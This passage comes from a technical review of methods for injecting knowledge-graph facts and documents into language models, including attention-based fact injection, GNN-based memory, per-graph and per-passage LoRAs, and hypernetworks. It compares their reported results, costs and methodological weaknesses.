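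In a middle layer, the right triple usually received the most attention. Keyword search ranked it first slightly more often when the question used the exact name from the graph, but less often when the names differed, such as "Euler's Building" in the question and "Euler's Edifice" in the graph.

The model was also trained to apologize when the facts did not contain the answer to a question. In a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, adding facts did not make it fail to recognize more of the unanswerable ones. It did wrongly refuse more of the answerable ones, but these refusals increased faster when the facts were given as text in the prompt.

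The refusals depend on how many layers receive the facts. With facts in every third layer, answers were about as good but refusals were less precise, and with facts in every tenth layer, the model never refused. In the early layers, the injected vectors varied little between triples. The developers suspect that these vectors act as a soft prompt that guides how the model uses the facts, much as G-Retriever's pooled graph token seems to adapt the model to its task.

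### Training the attention to find the right fact

KBLaM learns where to attend from the answer loss alone. Yu, Huang and Liu (2025), in *SR-KI*, add a loss on the attention itself. They first train KBLaM-style adapters for Qwen2.5 7B. To find the layer where correct facts matter most, they then give one layer at a time the correct facts and all the others random wrong ones. The 25th layer gives the best results, and they call it the retrieval layer.

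For each right entry j, the added loss is

−log( exp(aⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(aᵢ/τ) )

where a is an entry's attention score in the retrieval layer, averaged over the prompt tokens. The sum covers the right entry and the wrong ones with the highest scores. The constant τ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences. If the right entry scores 0.1 more than a wrong one, its exponential is about 7.4 times as large.

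When the model answers a question, each layer up to the 25th keeps only the 100 entries with the highest scores, and the later layers reuse the 25th layer's selection. Without this reuse, accuracy with 10,000 entries drops from 78.0% to 50.0% on one of the tests below.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on Chinese facts from Wikidata. Every fact has a second entry that links it to a random letter, and the model must give both the answer and the letter. The table shows the percentage of letters the model got right and the BERTScore of its answers, which measures how similar their words are to those of the reference answers, with 1 for a perfect match.

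| Entries | Letter: text in prompt | Letter: KBLaM | Letter: SR-KI | Answer: text in prompt | Answer: KBLaM | Answer: SR-KI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.3 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 0.985 | 0.873 | 0.855 |
| 300 | 61.9 | 92.9 | 97.8 | 0.976 | 0.834 | 0.829 |
| 1,000 | – | 78.2 | 94.7 | – | 0.685 | 0.782 |
| 10,000 | – | 0.9 | 78.0 | – | −1.271 | 0.668 |
| 40,000 | – | Out of memory | 69.4 | – | Out of memory | 0.604 |

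When text fits in the prompt, it gives clearly better answers than either kind of injection. It does worse on the letters, but the model given text had only four examples of the format, while the other two had trained on it.

KBLaM's collapse at 10,000 entries is surprising, since its developers report little loss at that size. The two tests used different languages, models and questions. The attention formula that Yu and colleagues give for KBLaM also omits the 100/M correction. If their run omitted it too, the facts may have drawn too much attention away from the question. That would also explain why KBLaM scored below the 4% expected from guessing letters.

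Attention in one layer is also a poor guide to what a model can find. With 1,000 entries, only 9.5% of the required entries ranked in the top ten by attention in KBLaM's 25th layer, yet the model gave the right letter 78.2% of the time. It must have found many of the required entries in other layers.

SR-KI finds facts better than a search that compares sentence vectors from the same encoder, but the advantage is small until the graph is large. With 1,000 entries, SR-KI put 94.2% of the required entries at the top of its ranking, compared with 93.0% for the search. With 40,000 entries, the figures were 80.3% and 71.1%. Yu and colleagues do not include the obvious baseline of putting the search's top results in the prompt as text.

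The extra loss also made the model worse at refusing unanswerable questions, and with larger graphs both SR-KI and KBLaM often failed to refuse them. KBLaM's developers found the reverse problem. SR-KI's failures may be partly because it always passes on its 100 best matches, however bad they are.

### Better training questions and a billion triples

The questions in KBLaM's training data cover only three properties, but a real graph may have thousands of relations. *ATLASKV* (Huang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) makes training data from an existing graph. It hides the subject or object of a triple and has a language model rewrite the relation as a noun. The hidden part becomes the value, and the rest becomes a key such as "the cause of John founded StockLemon.com". Adding "What is" or "Tell me" turns the key into a question. Because either the subject or the object can be hidden, the model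 can also learn to look up a subject from its object.

AtlasKV also searches the keys in stages. A clustering program groups similar keys, then groups those groups, and represents each group by a pooled key. With M triples, there are about M^(1/3) keys at the top level, M^(2/3) in the middle and M at the bottom. By default, each attention layer selects the best 128 top-level keys, then the best 64 middle-level keys within those groups, then the best 16 triples within those.

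For a billion triples, the top level has 1,000 keys. The 128 that best match the query lead to 128,000 middle keys, and the 64 best matches among those lead to 64,000 triples. The model therefore compares its query with 193,000 keys instead of a billion, and the number grows with the cube root of the graph's size.

Huang and colleagues report that this uses less than 20 gigabytes of graphics memory for a billion triples, while KBLaM needs more than 40 gigabytes for 100,000. The rest of the graph is stored in the computer's main memory. The sentence encoder in their accuracy tests produces vectors of 384 numbers, so at two bytes per number, a billion keys and a billion values would take up about 1.5 terabytes before the adapters enlarge them.

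The accuracy tests go up to only 10,000 triples. The table shows how often, in per cent, the right triple received the most attention in the 15th layer. Pes2o and CC are test sets that Huang and colleagues made from two large graphs. For KBLaM, the table gives the better result from two training lengths.

| Test set and number of triples | KBLaM | AtlasKV with pruning | AtlasKV without pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
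| Enron, 100 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
| Enron, 10,000 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Pes2o, 100 | 25.5 | 87.3 | 92.7 |
| Pes2o, 10,000 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 47.3 |
| CC, 100 | 23.6 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| CC, 10,000 | 3.6 | 40.0 | 61.8 |

Without pruning, AtlasKV's attention is mathematically equivalent to KBLaM's, so the large gap between the first and last columns probably comes from the training data. Some of the gap arises because Huang and colleagues made the Pes2o and CC questions in the same way as their training questions. But AtlasKV also scores higher on Enron, where the questions cover exactly the three properties in KBLaM's training data. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/55, which suggests that each test had about 55 questions, so small differences mean little.

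Pruning lowers scores by up to 31 points at 10,000 triples, and a billion would be a much harder test. By the published formula, a graph of 10,000 triples has about 22 top keys, and the model keeps up to 128, so the first stage removes nothing. With a billion triples, it would have to discard 872 of the 1,000 top keys, and a mistake there would lose the answer for that layer. The billion-triple result covers only memory use, so it doesn't show whether the method stays accurate at that size. Putting the facts in the prompt as text again gave the best answers when they fitted, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 when GPT-4o judged how well the answers matched the references.

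### What is lost when triples stand alone

KBLaM, SR-KI and AtlasKV encode each triple separately, without a GNN. The set of triples still contains the whole graph, but nothing marks where the object of one triple is the subject of another.

Answering the question "What is the weakness of a piggybank's material?" requires two triples, (piggybank, material, ceramic) and (ceramic, weakness, breaks easily). The second triple's key, "the weakness of ceramic", does not match the question well, because the word "ceramic" is not in the question. One layer could find the first triple and add "ceramic" to a token's vector, and a later layer could use that vector to find the second. KBLaM's design does not rule this out, but its developers and Yu and colleagues leave such multi-hop questions to future work. These questions may be harder for SR-KI, because its later layers can use only the 100 entries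 that the 25th layer selected. With a GNN, two rounds of message passing could bring both facts into the vector for piggybank before the language model starts.

The KBLaM paper suggests a form of attention that links two triples when the value of one is the name in the other. This would restore some of the graph's structure, but a triple's key and value vectors might then depend on its neighbours, so correcting one triple could mean recomputing the vectors for several.

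### A graph memory read at several layers

*Beyond Prefixes* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines a graph encoder with attention inside the language model for knowledge graph completion. In this task, the model fills in the missing part of a triple such as (piggybank, material, ?).

Their encoder gives vectors to edges instead of nodes. GPT-4o writes a definition of each relation, and a sentence encoder turns it into a vector. Each edge next to the entity in the query then collects information from the eight neighbouring edges with the most similar definitions. 32 trained query vectors attend to all these edges and produce 32 memory tokens, each a different weighted mixture of the edges.

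The language model, Alpaca 7B, reads the memory in layers 25 to 32 through an extra attention step:

H′ = H + g · CrossAttention(H, M)

Here H holds the prompt tokens' vectors, M holds the memory tokens, and g is a trained number that starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. The memory has its own softmax, so adding it does not reduce the attention given to the prompt, whereas in KBLaM facts and prompt tokens share the same total attention weight.

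A separate program, AdaProp, first picks 20 candidate answers for each question. The table shows mean reciprocal rank on two standard graphs. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a right answer ranked second scores 0.5.

| Version | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| AdaProp alone | 0.417 | 0.562 |
| Memory tokens placed at the input | 0.425 | 0.558 |
| Ordinary graph embeddings as the memory | 0.464 | 0.603 |
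| Full method | 0.488 | 0.621 |

With the tokens placed at the input, the system performs about as well as the program that chose its candidates. It does clearly better when the tokens are read inside the layers through cross-attention. However, the input version also lacks the cross-attention and its LoRA, the only weights trained inside the language model, so the gain may come partly from having more trainable weights.

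The graph encoder seems to contribute less than where its output enters the model. On FB15k-237, using the encoder instead of ordinary embeddings raises the score by 0.024. When the encoder used the relations' names instead of GPT-4o's definitions, the score was 0.454, lower than with ordinary embeddings. Another comparison in the paper gives 0.471 for what appears to be the full method, so differences of about 0.02 may not mean much.

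### Updating node vectors in a middle layer

With 32 mixtures, a token still cannot pick out one particular node. GRAFF, from Chaudhary, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFF*, keeps a separate vector for every node and edge. It averages the word vectors in each name and places the results at the input, followed by the whole graph as text and then the question. All of this passes through the first few layers of Llama 3.2 3B. A two-layer GNN then updates each node's vector:

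h ← h + W_up · GNN(W_down · h)

The matrix W_down shrinks the vector for the GNN, and W_up expands it again. In the remaining layers, the question's tokens can attend to individual nodes whose vectors now include information from their neighbours.

Chaudhary and colleagues used G-Retriever's subgraphs for WebQSP and SceneGraphs. They also made a counterfactual version of ExplaGraphs by shuffling the nodes and the matching words in the questions while keeping the edges and the correct answers. The scores are percentages.

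| Method | WebQSP | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | Counterfactual set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 57.9 | 60.2 | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| G-Retriever | 67.4 | 83.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 |
| LoRA with the graph as text | 71.1 | 88.9 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| GRAFF | 72.2 | 92.5 | 90.2 | 79.4 |

The abstract's average gain of 10.14% is relative and depends heavily on the counterfactual set. On the other three sets, GRAFF beats LoRA by 1.1 to 4.9 points. Chaudhary and colleagues repeated each experiment with four random seeds and found all the differences statistically significant, though only just for WebQSP (p = 0.044). On WebQSP, GRAFF's lead was 1.0 points for one-hop questions and 2.1 for two-hop questions, which is consistent with the GNN helping to connect facts.

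The 21-point lead on the counterfactual set is much larger. Shuffling the nodes makes common sense useless, and LoRA falls to about the score that always guessing the more common answer would get on the original set. GRAFF must therefore be using something in its input that LoRA doesn't. It may be following the connections, but because the shuffle doesn't change the edges, it may also have learned that certain relation labels usually go with "support" or "counter". A swap test on the node vectors alone would test its use of the graph more directly.

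It is also unclear which weights Chaudhary and colleagues trained. The language model is frozen in their equations, but their description of the experiments mentions fine-tuning "the entire model". If they did fine-tune all of it, GRAFF had far more trainable weights than LoRA.

The ablation overstates the value of the node vectors because its text-only baseline is weak. That baseline scores 60.2% on ExplaGraphs and 58.3% on SceneGraphs, the same as prompt tuning, a weak training method. LoRA scores 88.9% and 85.3% with the same text.

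The GNN worked best between the sixth and eighth layers, and putting one in every layer lowered the SceneGraphs score from 90.3% to 85.7%. Liu and colleagues found instead that more layers helped, but their layers all read the same memory, whereas GRAFF needs a new GNN for each layer. GRAFF also lengthens the prompt by three positions per triple, on top of the triple's text, so a graph with 25 edges adds 75 positions.

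### KnowLA and the knowledge a model already has

*KnowLA* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts with entity embeddings and gives the model no triples. The embeddings are vectors that TransE has learned from a whole graph. TransE adjusts these vectors until the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lies close to the object's. The vector for piggybank therefore reflects its connections without listing them.

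For each important word in the question, KnowLA finds up to five entities with matching names. One added layer compares the word's vector with the entities' vectors, takes a weighted average of them and mixes the result into the word's vector. The average includes a trained "sentinel" vector, which can take most of the weight if no entity fits. Luo and colleagues train this layer together with a LoRA on 52,000 general instructions, keeping Llama 2 7B and the entity embeddings frozen.

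They also trained a version with random vectors in place of the embeddings. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Version | CommonsenseQA | Social IQA | BIG-Bench Hard | WebQSP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone, rank 16 | 56.92 | 52.61 | 28.93 | 67.55 | 68.70 |
| LoRA alone, rank 32 | 57.90 | 53.17 | 28.79 | 67.43 | 67.97 |
| KnowLA, random vectors | 57.49 | 52.61 | 29.26 | 67.68 | 69.34 |
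| KnowLA, ConceptNet | 58.39 | 53.22 | 30.19 | 68.12 | 69.40 |
| KnowLA, Wikidata | 57.90 | 53.21 | 29.39 | 67.49 | 68.92 |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, KnowLA gains 0.70 points with ConceptNet vectors and 0.64 with random vectors, which also beat Wikidata vectors. ConceptNet's advantage over random vectors is larger on CommonsenseQA, but still only 0.9 points, or 11 of 1,221 questions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra layer or from training with it, whatever vectors it contains.

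Luo and colleagues argue that KnowLA activates knowledge already stored in Llama 2. One of their examples is a question about what the snark turns into in Lewis Carroll's poem. KnowLA with ConceptNet correctly answered "Boojum", while LoRA alone got it wrong. ConceptNet has no entity for the Boojum, so the answer must have come from the model's own weights. But this is one selected question, KnowLA with Wikidata also got it wrong, and two models trained differently will often disagree on some questions.

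For a more general test, they compared the last token's vector before and after each feed-forward layer on 100 TriviaQA questions. The vector changed more with KnowLA than with LoRA alone, especially in the upper layers. They interpret a larger change as a sign that the model has drawn more knowledge from the layer, since feed-forward layers are thought to store facts.

A larger change need not mean more knowledge, because a layer can just as well push a vector towards a wrong answer. There is also a problem with where the added layer sits. Luo and colleagues place it after the 32nd of Llama 2's 32 layers. At that point, the last token has already passed through every feed-forward layer, so the entity vectors cannot have affected the changes they measured. The changes would have to come from the LoRA, which learned different weights because it trained alongside the new layer. (Their diagram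 shows the layer between two others, so the stated position may be wrong.)

The activation analysis compares three knowledge graphs with LoRA alone and with the original Llama 2, but not with the random version. The TriviaQA scores suggest that random vectors could well lead to similar changes, in which case the changes would have little to do with the graph. KnowLA also improved results on tasks that need few facts, such as naming geometric shapes, where accuracy rose from 9.2% to 19.2%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to activated knowledge too, but a general effect of training would explain it at least as well.

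### Training, updates and selection

The six designs differ in what they train, whether someone can change a fact without retraining, and how precisely a token can select facts.

| System | What training changes | Changing a fact | What a token can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBLaM | Adapters and extra query matrices | Replace one key and value | Any single triple |
| SR-KI | The same, with an added attention loss | Replace one key and value | One of 100 preselected entries |
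| AtlasKV | The same parts as KBLaM | Replace one key and value, and update the clusters | One of 16 preselected triples |
| Graph-as-Memory | Graph encoder, projector and a LoRA on the cross-attention | Recompute the memory | One of 32 mixtures of edges |
| GRAFF | GNN and its projections, perhaps the whole model | Edit the graph and its text | Any single node or edge |
| KnowLA | Added layer and a LoRA | Retrain some of the embeddings and the model | Up to five entities per word, but no individual facts |

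KBLaM, SR-KI and AtlasKV provide the strongest evidence that facts can be changed without retraining, because they were tested on triples that were not in the training data. GRAFF also has to handle new graphs at test time. Graph-as-Memory was trained and tested on the same graph, so its results do not show how well it would work after a fact is corrected. The correction would change its memory, but the trained weights may still encode some of the old facts.

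## Graphs stored as weight updates

With stored injection, a program can discard the graph once its facts are in the language model's weights. The model then receives only the question, and the program needs no retriever or graph encoder.

### One LoRA for a whole graph

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, train a separate LoRA for each graph. They first turn the graph into four kinds of training text, using a language model (Qwen2.5 7B) to write the summaries and many of the questions:

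- every node description and every edge, each as a separate text
- summaries of sampled nodes, edges and subgraphs of up to 10 nodes, along with reworded versions
- questions that hide one part of a triple, such as "What is the relationship between piggybank and ceramic?"
- reasoning questions about a subgraph, some of which need several facts

The LoRA trains first on the node texts, edge texts and summaries, then on the questions. For FB15k-237, which has 272,115 training triples, the training data included 36,000 summaries, 16,000 questions about single facts or entities, and 4,000 reasoning questions.

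The questions are an important part of the training data. On FB15k-237, a model trained only on the node and edge texts scored 0.1%, while the untrained model scored 79.65%. The trained model had probably learned to recite facts and no longer answered in the expected form.

Feng and colleagues add the LoRA only to the feed-forward layers. On Scene Graph, the set of image questions from G-Retriever's tests, this scored 53.27%, compared with 43.10% for a LoRA on the attention layers and 50.36% for one on both. The result fits the view that feed-forward layers hold facts, though it comes from only one set of questions.

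### GRIP compared with text in the prompt

The table gives accuracies in per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. The first four rows use large knowledge graphs, and the model must name the relation between two entities, in most cases from 10 options. These graphs don't fit in a prompt, so the text version contains a sampled subgraph around the two entities. The last two rows use small graphs that fit in full. CLEGR-Reasoning describes invented underground railways.

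| Test set | No graph | Graph as text | GRIP | GRIP and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 79.65 | 79.19 | 88.75 | – |
| WN18RR | 14.74 | 41.19 | 64.30 | – |
| CoDEx-Medium | 83.09 | 73.32 | 94.42 | – |
| NELL23K | 77.38 | 81.38 | 87.74 | – |
| Scene Graph | 3.54 | 67.46 | 53.27 | 68.71 |
| CLEGR-Reasoning | 15.81 | 33.48 | 27.66 | 31.53 |

GRIP clearly outperforms the model given text on the large graphs, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that GRIP was trained on questions much like those in the test, while the other model had no training. When the questions about single facts were left out of training, GRIP's score on FB15k-237 fell to 81.34%, less than two points above the untrained model. The sampled text may also have been poor, since it lowered the CoDEx score by almost 10 points.

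Feng and colleagues removed the test triples from the large graphs before training, so the model has to infer each answer from other facts or from general patterns, such as which relations usually join a person to a country. These graphs therefore don't test whether the LoRA can recall a stored fact. A LoRA of rank 1 already did well on them. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the LoRA stores the graph in a highly compressed form, but a LoRA that had mostly learned general patterns could also be very small.

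Scene Graph is a better test of storage, because a model can't use general knowledge to work out what stands to the left of the tree in a particular picture. GRIP raises accuracy there from 3.54% to 53.27%, so the LoRA probably stores much of the graph. Some of the gain may come from learning which answers are common, since some training questions are modeled on examples from the benchmark. Testing the model on the same questions with the LoRA for a different picture would show how much.

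Putting the graph in the prompt as text still scores 14 points higher than GRIP on Scene Graph, although the result depends on the text format. Numbering the nodes and listing edges by number uses fewer than half as many tokens, but it lowered the text score to 46.60%. With Llama 3.1 8B, GRIP scored slightly higher than text on CLEGR-Reasoning (27.14% against 24.76%), and using both gave 32.75%.

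### Training time and changes to the graph

Training Llama 3.1 8B on FB15k-237 took 15,850 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The model then took 10.62 milliseconds per question, compared with 83.41 milliseconds when the prompt included a subgraph. This saves about 73 milliseconds per question, so it takes roughly 218,000 questions to make up for the training time. The method therefore suits a large graph that many people query, but makes little sense for a small one, such as the graph of a picture with 19 objects.

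To see what happens when a graph grows, Feng and colleagues split each graph into three parts and trained one LoRA on them in turn. On NELL23K, accuracy was 68.72% after the first part, 63.57% after the second and 82.44% after the third, compared with 87.74% when they trained on everything at once. The untrained model scored 77.38%, so a partly trained LoRA can score lower than no LoRA. On WN18RR, training in stages gave a better final score than training all at once (69.66% against 64.30%), but results on that graph vary a lot between runs.

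This test only adds facts. Correcting a fact is much harder than in KBLaM, because the old fact may also occur in several summaries and questions, and nobody knows which of the LoRA's weights store it. Further training on the new fact may not fully remove the old one. Feng and colleagues say GRIP is poorly suited to graphs that change often.

### One LoRA for each passage

If the units are smaller, a correction requires retraining only one of them. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (P-RAG) does this for text. A language model rewrites each passage once and generates three questions with answers. Each training sequence consists of the rewritten passage, a question and its answer, and the loss covers all three. P-RAG includes the questions because Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it.

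When a question arrives, a keyword search finds the three best passages. The program adds their updates to each feed-forward matrix it modifies:

W′ = W + α · (A₁B₁ᵀ + A₂B₂ᵀ + A₃B₃ᵀ)

where α is a fixed scale. The model answers from the question alone, and the program can then restore W.

The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for Llama 3 8B. PopQA questions are about single facts, while most questions in the other three datasets require several.

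| Question set | Text in prompt | P-RAG | P-RAG with warm-up | P-RAG and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.72 | 39.32 | 42.01 | 42.58 |
| HotpotQA | 22.77 | 35.63 | 44.99 | 45.59 |
| PopQA | 16.13 | 24.13 | 29.52 | 30.59 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.45 | 45.41 | 55.91 | 47.28 |

P-RAG beats text by 9.1 points on average. However, practice alone can also raise scores. Starting every LoRA from weights trained on 600 questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the test questions, adds another 7.0 points on average. Even without this warm-up, each LoRA is trained on three questions, while the model given text has no training. Putting the rewrites and generated questions in the prompt did not close the gap, but that control doesn't train the model to answer questions either.

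This may be why Rakotonirina and colleagues instead found that text outperformed a LoRA trained on the right document. P-RAG's advantage also depends on the model. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, P-RAG scored lower than text on HotpotQA (19.99 against 26.71) and ComplexWebQuestions.

P-RAG's developers estimate that preparing a passage takes as much computation as processing text 12 times its length. If leaving six passages out of the prompt saves about six passage lengths of processing per question, the savings offset the preparation once there are twice as many questions as prepared passages. With three passages per question, as in their experiments, there would have to be four times as many questions as prepared passages.

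### Storage for a thousand updates

A LoRA of rank r for a matrix with h rows and l columns contains r(h + l) numbers. In Llama 3 8B, h is 4,096 and l is 14,336, so a rank-2 update to one feed-forward matrix has 2 × 18,432 = 36,864 numbers. P-RAG's developers count two such matrices in each of the 32 layers, for a total of 2.36 million numbers, or 4.72 megabytes at two bytes each. But Llama 3's gated feed-forward layers have three matrices, so updating all three would make the total 50% larger.

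The same arithmetic gives the size of GRIP's updates for Llama 3.1 8B, whose matrices have the same dimensions.

| Update | Numbers | Size of one | Size of a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RAG passage, rank 2, two matrices per layer | 2.36 million | 4.7 MB | 4.7 GB |
| P-RAG passage, rank 2, three matrices per layer | 3.54 million | 7.1 MB | 7.1 GB |
| GRIP on one Scene Graph picture, rank 16 | 28.3 million | 56.6 MB | 56.6 GB |
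| GRIP on FB15k-237, rank 24 | 42.5 million | 84.9 MB | 84.9 GB |

The language model itself takes up about 16 gigabytes. A 100-word passage takes up about 600 bytes as text, so even the smallest update is nearly 8,000 times larger. A LoRA needs much less storage per fact when many facts share it. GRIP uses about 156 numbers per triple for FB15k-237, but about 416,000 per edge for a picture whose graph has 68 edges.

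### Producing the update in one pass

A hypernetwork avoids the separate training run for every document. *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (2025) introduces DyP-RAG, in which a trained "parameter translator" turns a retrieved document's embedding into a LoRA. This also removes the need to store a LoRA for every document, as *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out. But the LoRA can contain only the information about the document that the embedding retains, much as Knowformer's subgraph must fit into 200 numbers.

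Later hypernetworks take more than a single embedding as input. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the frozen language model processes the document, and the hypernetwork compresses the resulting internal vectors into a smaller set, then expands these into a LoRA. The hypernetwork is trained to make the model's word probabilities with only the LoRA match its word probabilities with the document in the prompt.

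*SHINE* (2026) adds trained memory tokens to the end of the document and collects their vectors at every layer of the language model. A small transformer combines information across layers and turns the vectors into a LoRA. SHINE showed no sign of having reached its capacity after training on 6 billion tokens.

In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained both systems with the same data, language model (Qwen3 4B) and LoRA size as their own hypernetwork, CLIK. The table gives average F1 scores over six sets of questions when the model was instructed to output only the answer.

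| What the model has | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Question only | 16.8 |
| LoRA from Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 |
| LoRA from SHINE | 21.2 |
| LoRA from CLIK | 30.0 |
| Document in the prompt | 50.4 |

Even CLIK provides only about 39% of the benefit of having the document in the prompt. Doc-to-LoRA is better than its score suggests. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, its answers contained 79% of the right words, but only 20% of the words in its answers were right. It evidently found many of the answers but did not follow the instruction to be brief. None of the three hypernetworks was trained with such an instruction, so part of the gap comes from format rather than knowledge.

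CLIK generates 21.2 million numbers for each document, but most of them hardly vary from one document to the next. Zhong and colleagues found that the variation is mainly in the B matrices of each feed-forward layer's final projection. A version that generates only these matrices and shares the rest across documents needs 1.47 million numbers per document and still averages 26.4.

### How the results change with scale

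Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as the networks grow. Their facts are triples from Wikidata written as sentences, and the hypernetwork usually receives four at a time, only one of which is relevant. They fitted curves of the form

loss = a · xᵇ

where x is the size of whatever they varied. An exponent b of −0.096, for example, means that doubling x multiplies the loss by 2^−0.096, or about 0.94. The table converts their exponents into the percentage by which the loss falls with each doubling.

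| What doubles | Familiar subjects | New subjects | New subjects, reworded | New subjects, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork width | 6.4 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Hypernetwork depth | 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Language model, with hypernetwork | 14.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| Language model, with ordinary LoRA | 15.9 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Language model, fully retrained | 15.9 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

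A larger language model helps more than a larger hypernetwork. On new subjects, the hypernetwork improves fastest as the language model grows, though its lead over full retraining is negligible for questions in their original wording.

These are rates of improvement, and a method that improves faster can still have a higher loss. On familiar subjects, the fitted curves give a loss of about 0.61 for the hypernetwork with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.56 for ordinary LoRA and 0.47 for full retraining. The largest hypernetworks were also bigger than the language model they were used with.

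It is unclear what the hypernetwork receives at test time. Dhankhar and colleagues write that the model has no access to the facts when it answers, but also that the hypernetwork produces its update from facts supplied at that point. This matters because the test triples do not occur in the training data, so if the hypernetwork doesn't receive them at test time either, the test can't measure recall of them. The questions involve up to four hops, but the input contains only one fact from the path, so the experiment also doesn't show that an update can hold a whole path.

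### What a graph version would need

DyP-RAG, Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE and CLIK all encode text. Dhankhar and colleagues come closest to encoding a knowledge graph, but their hypernetwork receives triples as sentences, and a shared name is the only indication that two triples meet at the same node.

A graph version could replace the document's token vectors with node vectors from a GNN. CLIK's generator already reads a sequence of vectors through attention, so the design may need little change. The teacher during training could be the same language model with the verbalised graph in its prompt. The hypernetwork would have to train on many different graphs, or it might learn only the facts of one. It would also have to outperform a text hypernetwork that reads the verbalised graph, since the text version is much simpler to build.

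Two recent designs let a GNN shape a LoRA, but neither takes a retrieved knowledge graph as its input. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphLoRA*, recommend films and books using a graph that links users to items. A GNN computes a vector for each user and item, and a projection shrinks it to r numbers, called z. In one layer of the language model, at the tokens that stand for the user and the item, the output is

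W·x + (α/r) · B · (A·x + 0.1·z)

Multiplying this out gives a graph term of 0.1 · (α/r) · B·z, which does not contain x, so the graph adds a vector to the layer's output without changing the weights. In Knowformer, by contrast, the size of the added vector depends on how well the token matches the graph's key. With r = 8, GraphLoRA's term is also limited to linear combinations of the eight columns of B. The GNN computes z from the graph at test time, so the program has to keep the graph.

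Mu and colleagues measured the probability that the system ranks an item the user likes above one the user dislikes. GraphLoRA scored 0.747 for films and 0.821 for books, while a version that doesn't combine information from neighbours in the graph scored 0.718 and 0.814. The graph seems to help with recommendations, where the links between users and items are the main evidence.

*iLoRA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does generate new weights for each example. It uses a patient's gut bacteria to tell two bowel diseases apart. The system selects 20 species, estimates how strongly each pair interacts in that patient, and uses a GNN to turn the resulting graph into the LoRA's A matrix. The B matrix is the same for every patient. The graph adds no outside facts, because the system infers it from the patient's own data.

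On 152 test patients, iLoRA scored 0.799 on the ranking measure used for GraphLoRA, compared with 0.762 for ordinary LoRA. The standard error of each score is probably around 0.036, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Without the step that removes weak edges, iLoRA scored 0.756. On a set of questions about group conversations, iLoRA raised F1 from 72.83 to 74.51.

iLoRA varies A and keeps B fixed, whereas most of the variation in CLIK's updates is in B. With B fixed, the update can respond to different inputs but always moves the output within the same few directions. That may be enough for a yes-or-no diagnosis. A knowledge graph with thousands of possible answers would probably need a B that changes as well.

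### Interference between updates

If a program adds the updates for two documents, the layer computes

W·x + ΔW₁·x + ΔW₂·x

For a question about the first document, the last term is interference. Averaging the updates halves both the interference and the useful term.

*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of SQuAD passages, merging the LoRAs for each group and then asking one question about each passage. The figures are F1 scores, with Gemma 2 2B used for Doc-to-LoRA and Qwen3 8B for SHINE.

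| Update | Doc-to-LoRA, 2 passages | 5 | 10 | SHINE, 2 passages | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Sum | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 24.1 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 24.7 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

Sums fail so badly with SHINE because its updates for different passages are very similar, with an average cosine of 0.888. If N updates have the same length and a pairwise cosine of c, their sum is √(N + N(N−1)c) times as long as one of them. A sum of ten is therefore about 9.5 times as long for SHINE and 4.8 times for Doc-to-LoRA, whose cosine is 0.144. The LoRAs that Yang and colleagues trained separately on each passage were almost at right angles, so a sum of ten would be only about 3.2 to 3.5 times as long. This may be why P-RAG can add three updates without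 badly damaging the model.

The length of the summed update is only part of the problem. When Yang and colleagues scaled the sum back to the average length of one update, SHINE scored 44.9 with two passages but only 21.7 with ten. Their own method, Latent Merger, combines the hypernetwork's internal vectors before generating the LoRA. This helps, but with ten passages SHINE still loses almost half its score and Doc-to-LoRA loses more than two thirds.

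The high cosine also means that most of a SHINE update is the same for every passage, much like G-Retriever's graph tokens. A hypernetwork for graphs could have the same problem, so it would need a swap test too.

Multi-hop questions make merging harder still. If one update holds the fact that a piggybank is ceramic and another holds the fact that ceramic breaks easily, the merged update has to keep both facts, and the model has to connect them. Doc-to-LoRA answered 36% of two-document questions correctly when Yang and colleagues averaged the internal vectors. Training Latent Merger on single-passage questions didn't improve this. Accuracy rose to 42% when they trained it on a mixture that included two-document questions, using a model with both documents in its prompt as the teacher.

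## What injection changes inside the model and in its behaviour

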